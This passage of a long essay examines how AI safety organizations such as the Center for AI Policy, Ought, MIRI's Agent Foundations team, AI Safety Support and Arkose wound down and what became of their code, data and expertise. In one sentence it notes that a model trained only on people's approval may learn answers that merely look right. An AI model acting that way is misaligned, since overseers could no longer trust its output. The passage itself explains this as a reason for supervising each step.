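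Former employees may still have knowledge that the documents lack. The members of the Center's government relations team each had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill, and they could take their judgment and contacts to another job. Staff with other skills have moved to new jobs in the field. The newsletter's writer, for example, later worked at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and then at the Center for AI Safety (Lawfare, *Jakub Kraus*). Hiring one of the former lobbyists would probably help a successor more than all the documents would. This is a reason to act early, while the lobbyists are still interested and their contacts are still in office.

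### Two accounts of why the money stopped

A successor would be asking many of the same donors for money, so it would want to know why the Center failed. The two public accounts of the failure differ in emphasis.

The closing post gives considerable weight to the Center's own mistakes. Several people told the former fellow that the Center had hired too quickly, which left some employees in unsuitable roles and the team short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The former fellow originally blamed the Center less, but changed their mind after people who knew the funders commented on a draft. Several other AI safety advocacy groups have started up without any public sign of money trouble, which lends some support to this account.

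Green-Lowe, the director, put more of the blame on the funders. In the appeal, he denied that bad budgeting had caused the crisis and said that none of the funders who declined had been able to share specific criticisms. A later post in the series reproduced a rejection that did include specific criticisms, from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). The foundation praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and thought its lobbying record was not strong enough. It added that money for groups of this legal type was scarce, partly because American donors can't take a tax deduction for gifts to them. Green-Lowe objected that the email contained no scores or benchmarks, so the Center could not tell how far short it had fallen.

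Both accounts could easily be right, and each suggests a different precaution. If hiring was the main problem, a new group should start with a few people who have worked in Congress and have them agree on a strategy before it hires more. If the funders were the problem, the group should ask them what results they expect before it hires anyone, and should not base the size of its team on one year of generous funding. The director wrote that knowing the donors' expectations in 2023 might have meant turning the work down or directing it differently.

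Neither account describes the disagreements among staff in detail. The former fellow did not feel entitled to speak for the people who left, and doubted that arguing in public would do any good. A successor could still ask about the disagreements privately, where people may be franker than in a post that their next employer can read.

### Use since the closure

There is no public sign that anyone has used the package, although several people had told the former fellow by the time the closing post appeared that they were excited by the idea of a new group like the Center. It is also unclear whether any congressional office has borrowed from the model bill since the closure.

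Either kind of use could easily go unreported. A founder who received confidential files would have little reason to announce it, and congressional offices do not always credit the groups whose wording they borrow. The former fellow could resolve some of the uncertainty, without revealing anything confidential, by reporting how many people have asked for the package and whether any of them went on to start something.

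## Releasing code while selling the product: Ought and Elicit, 2022 to 2023

Ought, a nonprofit AI lab, released much of its research code about a year before it sold its main product, Elicit, to a company. Elicit uses language models to help researchers find and summarize academic papers. In August 2022, Ought's staff of ten took questions from the public in Ought's *AMA*. Unlike the Center for AI Policy, Ought had a buyer for its most valuable work, and most of its team stayed together.

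### Splitting a question into parts that people can check

Ought studied factored cognition, the idea of breaking a hard question into small ones that people or AI models can answer without knowing the wider context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate in the same way, the next level adds another 10,000 copies. Ought wanted to know which questions such a system could answer.

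Ought's staff gave a more practical example in the 2022 session. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. A program could ask separately whether the participants were blinded, whether the researchers were, and whether there was a placebo. For the last question, it could ask a model about each paragraph of the paper in turn, checking whether it mentions a placebo. A person can check one of those answers in seconds, whereas checking a single answer about the whole study might mean reading the paper.

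Ought thought this approach would also make advanced AI safer. If developers train a model only on whether people approve of its final answers, the model may learn to produce answers that merely look right. Ought wanted people to supervise the steps instead, so they could see where the reasoning failed.

Ought's first experiments used people rather than models. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were contributing a combined total of over 150 hours a week. In one experiment, each participant judged a single step of an argument about a movie review, without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought found that this exposed some false arguments, but participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid. It described the method as brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

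### What Ought made public

In October 2022, Ought (2022) published its main release, a tutorial and a programming tool called the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which is for programs that call a language model many times. A user writes a "recipe" that splits a task into smaller ones, and ICE records every call and displays the run as a tree in a web browser. The user can click on any call to see the exact text sent to the model and its response, and can look for the step that caused a wrong final answer. Ought had already been using ICE in its work on Elicit.

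*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) taught the method through short recipes. One recipe, for answering questions about research papers, asks a model whether each paragraph answers the question, picks the paragraphs most likely to do so and has the model answer from those. Asked who took part in a medical study, the model gave the paper's first paragraph a 2.5% chance of answering the question and a later paragraph 47%. A reader can copy this recipe without installing ICE, so the tutorial is likely to outlast the tool.

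Ought also published a list of its earlier tools, reports and talks, with a sentence or two on most of them. According to one entry, a program called Affable succeeded another called Patchwork, so an outsider who wants to revive one of them knows which to choose.

In the 2022 question session, staff explained that they had moved from pure experiments to building a product because, when an experiment failed, they could not easily tell whether factored cognition was the problem or whether they had chosen a bad task to test it on. Anyone planning similar experiments would want to know this, but might not think to look for it in a forum thread.

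### A promised dataset

In spring 2022 Ought set out to collect examples of tasks in alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People disagreed about how much AI could help with this research, and Ought hoped that concrete tasks would make the disagreement easier to settle. In its *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, Ought offered $200 to $2,000 for each task it accepted and asked for two to 20 worked examples per task. It planned to put the tasks into a standard format after the 31 May deadline and release them under the MIT license, or the most permissive license it could.

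Ought does not appear to have released the dataset. The day before the deadline, one of the organizers wrote that two people would review the submissions over the next week and then write a summary, but the summary does not seem to be online either. Ought may still have paid the prizes and used the tasks privately to plan Elicit.

Much of the raw material survived anyway, because Ought had asked people to submit their tasks as public comments. The thread contains more than 20 proposals, such as finding hidden errors in old alignment papers and suggesting experiments that would challenge an assumption. Someone could copy the proposals into a spreadsheet in a day, but they would not learn which tasks Ought thought were good. They might also need permission from each contributor, because nobody released the collection under an open license. The dataset would probably be more useful now than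 in 2022, because Ought expected many of the tasks to be too hard for the models of the time and wanted to see whether later ones could do them.

### The sale to Elicit

Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users by August 2022 and more than 200,000 when it announced its first funding round a year later. Growth like that is expensive, and a nonprofit can't sell shares to investors to fund it.

In September 2023 Ought announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which was now a separate public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public benefit. Elicit had raised $9 million and employed most of Ought's former staff. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

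Donors had paid for Elicit's development, including $3.8 million in one fundraising round. Staff who were about to join the new company would have benefited from a low sale price, but American charities may not sell their property to insiders for less than it is worth. Ought therefore left the decision to three board members with no conflicting interest in the company: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nonprofit lawyers advised them, and they had an independent valuation of the intellectual property. Ought's announcement did not include the price, the size of Ought's stake in the company or a list of what it had sold.

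In the 2022 session, one of Ought's staff described a tension between features that help users and work that teaches researchers something new about alignment. They thought Ought would find it harder to choose well between the two if it were a for-profit. The board still considered the spin-off the best way to pursue Ought's mission, because it let Elicit raise money and grow.

### What an asset transfer leaves behind

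Elicit's purchase was an asset transfer, in which the buyer takes over specified assets, such as code, a trademark or a domain name, and the seller remains a separate legal entity. Staff who move must leave the seller and sign a contract with the buyer. The seller's contracts with third parties may transfer only if those parties agree.

When a whole organization changes hands, usually through a merger or a new board, whoever takes over gets everything, including the old email archive, the unfinished drafts and the hidden debts that Wilson warns about in the workshop notes.

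An asset transfer is safer for the buyer but can be worse for the records. Suppose a nonprofit sells a website that compares AI models, and the contract lists the code, the domain name and the user accounts. Nobody thinks to list a folder of failed experiments, because it has no commercial value. The folder stays with the nonprofit, whose one remaining director doesn't know it exists. The staff who could explain it now work for the buyer and may no longer be able to open it.

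Ought avoided some of this because so many of its staff moved together. People who had worked on Elicit for years could still ask each other why they had built something in a certain way. A handover document could hardly have preserved as much tacit knowledge. But these people now had a product to run, and outside researchers had less claim on their time than when the staff worked for a charity.

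The sale also made it less clear whom to ask for permission. Anyone can reuse ICE without asking because it has an MIT license. Whichever of Ought and Elicit now owns the copyright could release later versions on stricter terms, but in practice could not revoke the rights to copies people already have. But in June 2026 the public repository where Stuhlmüller and colleagues keep the tutorial's text showed no license, so a teacher who wanted to publish an updated version would first have to find out whether Ought or Elicit owns the text.

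### The released code since the sale

Somebody was still changing ICE well after most of the staff had left. According to an index of open-source projects from May 2025, the latest change to the code repository, Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (2022), was on 7 April 2025. The repository had 22 open issues, which are bug reports and requests that nobody had closed. SourcePulse's *ice by oughtinc*, an automated directory entry, dates the last change to around January 2026, but it also lists the wrong license, so the date may not be reliable. These late changes could be as small as a corrected typo.

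Parts of ICE probably still run. In November 2026 *Before We Start*, the installation page of Ought's tutorial, still called for Python 3.9, 3.10 or 3.11. Python's developers no longer provide security fixes for 3.9 and 3.10, and they plan to stop for 3.11 in October 2027. The tutorial's first recipe should work on 3.11, since it only prints a greeting. The mode in which a person types in the answers should work too.

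The recipes that call a model are less likely to still work. They usually used GPT-3 by default, and OpenAI announced that its older GPT-3 models would be unavailable from 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* later gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for one of the suggested replacements, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A copy of ICE that requests any of these models by name will presumably get an error message. A programmer could probably switch it to a current model in an afternoon. The recipe for reading papers might take longer, because it needs the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", which not every newer model provides.

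At least two outside developers have built on ICE. *langchain-visualizer* adapts its viewer for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. The developer preferred ICE's display to LangChain's own, partly because ICE colors the parts of a prompt that a program has filled in. The instructions mention the cost of a model that OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, so the project probably began while Ought was still active or soon afterwards. More recently, the developer omarmung rewrote ICE in TypeScript, another programming language, and named the project *icejs*. It had only one recorded change by May 2026, and it is hard to tell whether anyone uses it.

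So ICE passes the hardest of the three tests for preserved knowledge, at least modestly, because other people found the code useful enough to build on. However, they used it as a general tool for inspecting programs, and neither project seems to be safety research. The repository's 563 GitHub stars in March 2026 add little evidence of this usefulness, since users give stars to projects they like or want to find again.

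Ought has maintained its own website less well. Ought's *Updates* listed the spin-off first in January 2026, but in September 2026 Ought's home page still described it as a research lab and asked for donations, without mentioning the sale. In March 2026, Ought's GitHub profile still listed Elicit as one of its projects and invited people to apply for jobs. These pages could easily mislead a donor or job applicant. Two sentences on each page would fix this, so it is the easiest piece of Wilson's advice that Ought did not follow.

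### How quickly code, data and links decay

Several large studies suggest that ICE's problems are typical. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) tried to run more than 9,000 files of statistical code that researchers had deposited in the Harvard Dataverse archive, and 74% failed. After the team automatically fixed some common problems, such as file paths that existed only on the original author's computer, 56% still failed. More of them might have run if someone had fixed them by hand.

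In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019) tried to run about 864,000 notebooks (documents that mix code with text and results) from GitHub. Only 24% ran without an error, and 4% gave the same results as before. Many of the notebooks were probably homework or quick experiments, so a research group's notebooks may do better.

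Data that researchers keep to themselves also tends to get lost. Vines, Albert and colleagues (2014) requested the data behind 516 biology papers, aged two to 22 years, for their study *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*. Among papers whose authors reported what had happened to the data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% with each year of age. At that rate, a dataset that started with a 90% chance of surviving would have about a 58% chance after ten years and 18% after 20. The odds of finding a working email address for one of the main authors also fell, by 7% a year. A closing team that plans to share files on request runs similar risks.

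Web links often stop working. In *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later.

An archival deposit deals with only some of these problems. Whoever controls a GitHub account can change or delete the code in its repositories. An archive such as Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN and free for ordinary deposits, keeps a fixed copy and assigns it a DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to the record if the original website disappears. Users can cite the DOI to identify the exact version they used. ICE's citation instructions list a technical report but no identifier for the code itself. Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive that automatically copies public repositories, may well have saved the code.

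Archiving code does not keep it working, and most of the archived files in the Dataverse study failed. Recording the version of each dependency, as Wilson advises, helps with ordinary programs, but code that calls an AI model also needs the model's saved replies. For example, *langchain-visualizer* lets users replay a recorded run without access to the original model. The Factored Cognition Primer also links to recorded runs, but they are on Ought's own website, which may not last.

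### When release makes sense

ICE was close to an ideal case for release because it was easy to publish, contained little that could hurt anyone, and was useful to people who had never heard of factored cognition. Other organizations may find the decision harder.

Maintenance is probably the weakest reason not to release code. A closing team will not fix the bugs users report, but it can say so at the top of the repository and make the repository read-only. ICE's instructions describe the tool as under active development, which could leave a user waiting for a reply that never comes. Old code is also easier to repair than it used to be, since AI coding agents can do much of the tedious updating. They also make it easier to rewrite a tool from scratch, which strengthens Wilson's case for saving data before code.

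Confidentiality is a much better reason, because the questions researchers typed into Elicit could reveal what they planned to study next. None of them had agreed to have their questions published. A team can release a program without its users' data, as long as someone checks that the test files contain no private examples.

Ought's staff said in 2022 that they could monitor Elicit and restrict harmful uses. That works for a service that runs on its operator's computers, but nobody can monitor a program that strangers have downloaded. The resulting risk of misuse is small for ICE but would be large for a collection of prompts that reliably get AI models to ignore their safety training. A group holding such a collection should give it to a few trusted researchers instead of releasing it publicly.

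When a charity sells its work, the board has to get a fair price, and a buyer will usually pay less for code that its competitors can download. The buyer may therefore object if the charity waits until the sale to release its research tools. Ought had released ICE and the tutorial about a year before the sale, so those versions were not open to negotiation, and the release did not stop Elicit from raising $9 million. A charity that has not released its tools before a sale could still ask for a contract clause that lets it publish its research records, or that requires the buyer to release old code once it is no longer in commercial use.

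## Ending a research team without closing: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, ended its Agent Foundations team in June 2024 and carried on with other work. Unlike most of Ought's staff, who had moved together to Elicit, the team's researchers had no shared employer to go to. Several kept working on the same problems, and by late 2026 at least three were colleagues again at a much richer organization. MIRI has less to show for a separate set of research programs that it started in 2017, kept private and largely gave up in 2020. Outsiders still know very little about what those programs tried.

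### Ideal agents and their successors

The Agent Foundations team studied mathematical questions about how an ideal agent would reason. Theories of decision-making often treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on, like a player looking at a chessboard. A real AI system is part of the world, is much smaller than it, and may have to reason about itself. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) lists these as the main difficulties in describing such a system formally.

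One of MIRI's best-known results, logical induction, is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet. Suppose a program has to guess whether a distant digit of pi is a 7. The answer is fixed, so standard probability theory allows only 0% or 100%. A program without time to calculate the digit should presumably say about 10%.

The team also asked when an agent can trust its successor. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, describes the problem in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). An AI system that can rewrite itself might produce a smarter version, and would need to judge whether that version would still be safe. It can't predict in detail what something smarter will do, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the new version's goals. People face much the same problem when they decide whether to trust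 an AI system.

### Why MIRI turned to policy

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until 2017, when the new programs took priority. In a strategy update announced in 2024, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders thought that technical work, at MIRI or anywhere else, was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. They also found that, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than they had expected. MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people.

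One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. Thiergart thought research was still what MIRI did best over the longer term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards.

MIRI could have afforded to keep the team for a while, since it expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. Its leaders ended the team because they no longer expected its work to succeed in time. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, laid off its staff because it had about a month's money left.

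### Three options for the team

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI reported that its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, but had decided to part ways instead. The newsletter did not cover salaries, records or unfinished work, though what happens to these usually differs considerably among the three options.

Redirecting the team would have kept everyone on salary and left the files where they were. The greatest harm would have been to the unfinished mathematics. A researcher reassigned to write about safety standards might have worked on a half-finished proof only on weekends, though colleagues could still have asked them what it was meant to show.

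Under fiscal sponsorship, the researchers would have run their own project with donations restricted to it. A sponsor typically handles payroll and accounting in exchange for a percentage of the donations. The researchers could probably have kept their email accounts and shared files, and continued their unfinished work for as long as they could raise money for their own salaries. MIRI modeled this arrangement on AI Impacts, a small research group known for surveying AI researchers about when they expect various advances.

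MIRI stopped paying the researchers when they parted ways. It presumably still owned the files, and neither MIRI nor the researchers seem to have said publicly whether the researchers could take unpublished notes with them. The people who understood the unfinished work had left, so it would continue only if somebody else paid them.

MIRI's only explanation was that parting ways "made the most sense." Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the senior researchers who had championed the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about its work. That explains why they didn't want to keep paying for it, but not why they rejected sponsorship, which would have let other donors cover the cost. They may not have wanted the administrative work and legal risk of hosting research they had lost hope in. The team's researchers may also have expected to raise money more easily without a connection to MIRI's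 campaign to halt AI development.

### The two years after the split

The decision cut into research time before it took effect. Demski wrote in August 2024 that much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into discussions about the team's future, and later into grant applications and job hunting. By then he had been out of work for a little over a month and had set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pay monthly. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier to earn a salary.

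Larger funders then contributed. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) reports that grants and donations had covered his work for 2025 and 2026 and that he was raising money for 2027. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, named after Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. It also lists two grants totaling $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), a new organization for this kind of research. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile for prospective students, gives his affiliation as AFFINE.

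Half of the Eisenstat grant was to go to MIRI and half to Ashgro, a charity that sponsors AI safety projects. So about a year after rejecting sponsorship for the whole team, MIRI was apparently willing to accept money for one researcher's program.

Sponsorship of this kind is common. Ashgro was due to receive all or part of eight of the grants on the same list, including both of AFFINE's. Another charity, Lightcone Infrastructure, was to receive $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth. A team about to lose its host can therefore look for a sponsor without first founding a charity, although Littauer and colleagues warned that getting accepted can take a long time. The team should also ask its old host for written permission to take files with it, because a new sponsor can't give researchers access to another organization's records.

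The former team's researchers also kept publishing. In December 2024 Garrabrant, Eisenstat and several others released *Factored space models*, which is about telling lasting patterns from coincidences. If you roll a fair die, whether the result is even and whether it is at most 2 are statistically independent, but only by coincidence. If the die is loaded, the independence will usually disappear. If you roll two separate dice, a fact about one stays independent of a fact about the other however you load each die. This is called structural independence. *Factored space models* proves that two quantities remain independent under every such loading exactly when they depend on separate parts of the process that produced them.

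Demski continued his work on trust in two papers. *Understanding Trust*, drafted in 2024, treated an agent's changes to itself as a special class of action whose effects are known and certain. *Communication & Trust*, from 2025, replaced that assumption with a more realistic one, that any action can have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. Demski considers the second paper an incremental improvement.

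He also brought new people into the research by supervising four people in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a program for part-time research projects. Two of them became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*. He recorded most of the group's meetings so that others could learn the research agenda, but he disliked listening to himself and found the editing difficult. By January 2026 he had posted only two videos, almost unedited, with more to come.

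### A new home for the research

Three of the former MIRI researchers, Demski, Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, have since joined the nonprofit Resolution. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 461*, it launched in June 2026 as Sequent and brought together researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. Resolution reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it has a grant of up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. By comparison, MIRI spent about $5.6 million in total in 2024.

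Jeremy Gillen, one of the new team's five members, wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team plans to continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team." He had also worked at MIRI, on a different team. The new team's first projects include more work on trust and a study of concepts that builds on Eisenstat's theory of condensation. Demski had written in January that this theory was the main reason he hoped researchers might soon be able to define ideas such as agency and alignment precisely.

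Gillen thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above most technical work. MIRI ended the original team for similar reasons. The researchers and their former employer seem to disagree less about the work's chances of being useful than about whether it is worth doing anyway.

The people who left took with them knowledge that would have been hard to put in a handover package, such as which problems are worth a year's effort and which approaches they had already found disappointing. Published work also helped preserve knowledge. Gillen tells newcomers that the best way to understand the motivation for most of the research is to read *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant wrote at MIRI. Someone who never worked there can start with it, then ask Demski and Garrabrant about whatever it leaves out.

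This kind of continuity is fragile. It depended on particular people staying in a small field through two years of uncertain funding, and on a large new nonprofit wanting to hire them, which nobody could have counted on. It is also hard to say how much was lost, because MIRI's announcement named only Garrabrant. Outsiders can't easily check how many of the team left the field, and they wouldn't know about any ideas that were lost as a result.

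### The programs that began in 2017

In 2017 MIRI started several research programs alongside agent foundations. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said the work would stay private until at least late that year. In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research private by default. It would release results only by explicit decision, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous research.

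MIRI described the programs in outline. Developers train almost all modern AI systems by gradient descent, a method that adjusts a system's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting systems can be very capable, but their reasoning is hard to inspect. MIRI wanted a different way to build AI that people could understand and control from the start. Its programmers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares, then the executive director, wrote in the 2018 update that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

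Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed." He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the research, and MIRI continued to support the project on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

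Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was wrong. An outsider deciding whether to repeat the attempt would need to know which, because a better team might succeed if the execution was poor but not if the theory was wrong. MIRI does not appear to have since published anything that settles the question.

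MIRI also does not seem to have said which designs it tried, what the code could do, how many people worked on it or how the rescue attempts ended. The programs probably cost several million dollars in total, since MIRI called them its largest focus over several years and spent more than $7.4 million in 2020 alone.

A reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal asked for this sort of information, suggesting that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could give the hours spent, the general type of project and whether the work was still going. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that secrecy was not the main reason MIRI published no full list of its outputs, and that it preferred donors who didn't need one. Speaking personally, Sabien added that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing." The dates don't quite match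 the 2017 programs, so Sabien may have meant something else, and without a full list outsiders can't easily tell.

### The case for secrecy and its cost

MIRI's main argument was that nobody can tell beforehand whether an idea for making AI controllable will also make it more powerful. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Publishing interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, could not have sped up anyone's computer. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though a programmer can run an image classifier without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them might have brought dangerous AI closer.

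Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely in private, because they didn't have to judge the danger of each idea before mentioning it to a colleague. He doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed notes. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism, but most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations.

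MIRI expected this policy to result in fewer recruits, less outside feedback and more difficulty raising money. It also recognized that other people might waste time rediscovering its results. However, it did not list what would happen if the research failed. Nobody was going to write up an abandoned program, so outsiders got neither the research notebooks nor a summary. Someone who now has an idea for replacing gradient descent can't find out whether MIRI already spent a year on it.

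Secrecy may also have made failure more likely. Demski thinks it slows research considerably by removing feedback, although he accepts that some dangerous work should stay private. Thomas Kwa, who worked on a later private team at MIRI in 2022 and 2023, gave an example in an online conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The team needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group. Since their own ideas often grew out of his, they would have had to trace where each one came from, which discouraged them from sharing anything. When they eventually talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

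MIRI's argument is a much better reason to withhold technical details than to withhold an account of what went wrong. A two-page account could describe the broad approach, the staff time spent and the point where progress stopped, without any code or proofs. If even that seemed too risky, MIRI could show the account to only a few trusted researchers, an option it deliberately kept open in 2018.

The danger of publishing may also have changed. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI's ideas were less likely to speed up AI if deep learning was already close to matching human intelligence, because developers would have little time to use them. MIRI's leaders now think AI could reach that level soon, so by his reasoning the case for secrecy is weaker. But AI systems can now do some research themselves, and might quickly develop an old idea that no person had time to pursue.

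Soares expected that MIRI would later be better placed to decide what to release. The risks of release do become clearer with time, but some of the people who worked on the 2017 programs left years ago, and the rest will forget why they abandoned one design and kept another. If MIRI waits until 2030 to open the files, there may be nobody who can explain them.

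## Closing posts by founders: AI Safety Support, Arkose and Coordinal

Outsiders know little about MIRI's abandoned programs because nobody there published a proper account of them. Some founders of smaller projects have been more open. AI Safety Support, Arkose and Coordinal Research each ended with a public post. These range from a few short paragraphs to a long history with appendices. Someone starting a similar project could learn from all three, but they would also have to read the comments and old funding appeals.

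### AI Safety Support's short notice

AI Safety Support helped people who wanted to work on AI safety, especially those with no contacts in the field. It offered free health coaching, a newsletter and fiscal sponsorship, and ran the AI Alignment Slack. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* dates the closure to July 2023 and lists $425,000 in grants up to July 2022, nearly half from the FTX Future Fund. Nobody seems to have said whether the Future Fund's collapse contributed to the closure.

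JJ, who ran the organization, announced an "indefinite pause" in a few short paragraphs, expecting that waiting to write a longer explanation would mean never writing one. JJ said a lack of funding was only part of the reason but did not give the rest. A fuller explanation does not seem to have followed.

In reply to readers' questions, JJ said that burnout was the other reason, and that the money had run out while the group waited for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to many small AI safety projects. A private donor could have paid for a year but hesitated, assuming that the fund's silence meant it had found a problem. A few days after announcing the pause, JJ learned that the fund was short of money and would already have rejected the application if it had thought the work was below its usual standard. JJ thought that knowing this a few weeks earlier, and telling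 the donor, might have solved the funding problem.

A newcomer who knows that story can ask a slow funder whether the delay is about the application or the funder's own finances, and pass the answer on to other donors. JJ's notice didn't include the story, which might never have become public if nobody had asked. The comments can also be misleading, since another commenter blamed the closure entirely on a lack of funding.

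Some of the services continued. The Australian charity behind AI Safety Support went on supporting several other projects, and one commenter hoped that a volunteer group called AI Safety Quest would take over some of the other services. The Slack workspace also survived. *In-person AI safety communities*, an undated online directory, describes it as very active and the biggest real-time online community for people interested in AI safety. There seems to be no public record of who, if anyone, took it over, so a researcher who wanted to save its old conversations would first have to find out whom to ask.

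The closure also left at least one informal plan unresolved. A commenter had talked to AI Safety Support about sponsoring work visas in the United Kingdom within a year or two, and said the closure might affect their decision to move there. Someone replied that plans for a British research organization had not been dropped. Such plans are rarely written down, so a closing team would need to ask each staff member what they have told people to expect.

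JJ's experience of fiscal sponsorship probably survived best. By the time of the notice, JJ had started Ashgro, a charity that later sponsored several former MIRI researchers and many other projects. On Ashgro's website, *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of an online AI safety guide credits the charity with working out how to pay a team spread around the world. The research group Apart set aside $47,600 of a $954,800 budget, about 5%, for Ashgro's services. JJ already knew this work from AI Safety Support and could continue it, so the closing notice did not need to preserve that knowledge.

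### What Arkose's figures can show

Arkose's closing post (2025) gave newcomers much more information to plan with. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and only 4% of the professionals had more than one. Only 52% gave feedback, and Arkose reported that 78% of those said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

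About 126 of the 311 people, or 41%, said that the call helped in this way, and about 149 gave no answer. The true share who benefited could be anywhere from 41%, if none of those 149 did, to nearly 90%, if all of them did. People who enjoyed a conversation are probably more willing to fill in a form about it, so the true share is more likely to be below the 78% found among those who answered than above it.

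The callers filled in the first form right after the call, before they had time to do much. A professor might finish a call enthusiastic and forget about it once term starts. Arkose therefore sent a second form six months later, and it reported in a funding appeal that professionals had taken a variety of concrete steps. Some of them would have taken those steps without a call. A successor could test this by putting a random half of the people who request a call on a six-month waiting list and comparing the two groups at the end of the six months. This would delay help for some people, but it would give funders a far better estimate of what the calls achieve.

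There is some reason to think the calls made a difference. More than half came from emails to researchers with work accepted at leading machine learning conferences. Arkose said on the funding website Manifund that 46% of the researchers on these calls had known nothing about AI safety, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Few of them would have been about to move into the field on their own.

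The figures also help with budgeting. Arkose estimated that each call cost about $1,000 in total. If the people who gave no feedback felt the same as those who did, each reported acceleration cost roughly $1,300. If none of them benefited, it cost about $2,500. Arkose thought bringing a senior researcher into the field one to three months sooner was a great outcome, and a donor can decide whether it is worth that much. A founder can also estimate the effort involved, because Arkose sent 200 to 500 invitations a week and 2.3% of people responded, which is about five to twelve responses a week.

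These figures are less useful for learning how to run a good call. Victoria Brook took over from Vael Gates as Arkose's executive director in 2024, and the 78% combines calls from both periods. Many of the testimonials on a copy of Arkose's website praise Gates by name for knowing the field well and tailoring the advice. A new group could use exactly the same format and do worse because its adviser knew less.

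Arkose gave some practical advice in its Manifund answers rather than in its closing post. Many researchers needed to hear that AI safety is a serious field whose papers appear at top conferences and whose projects get funding. Arkose often discussed currently open grants with professors. It also offered to privately share summaries of calls that had particularly high or low impact with people interested in its work. A new adviser would probably learn more from these than from the survey results. Arkose was cautious about publishing individual cases for privacy reasons, but it could have described what the best and worst calls had in common without identifying anyone.

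In its closing post, Arkose invited anyone planning a similar project to email Brook. The address was on Arkose's own domain, so it has the same weakness as the Center for AI Policy's. Arkose also warned that this kind of outreach carries risks, but it explained one possible risk, that a bad call might put a senior researcher off AI safety, only when a reader asked why funders had declined. It expected its lists of papers, opportunities and researchers to stay online with less frequent updates.

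### Coordinal's long account

Ronak Mehta's 2026 account of Coordinal Research is the fullest of the three. Coordinal was a startup, incorporated as an ordinary company, that aimed to automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask, for example, to repeat a published experiment with one change. AI agents would write the code, run the experiment and return a report and a record of their work.

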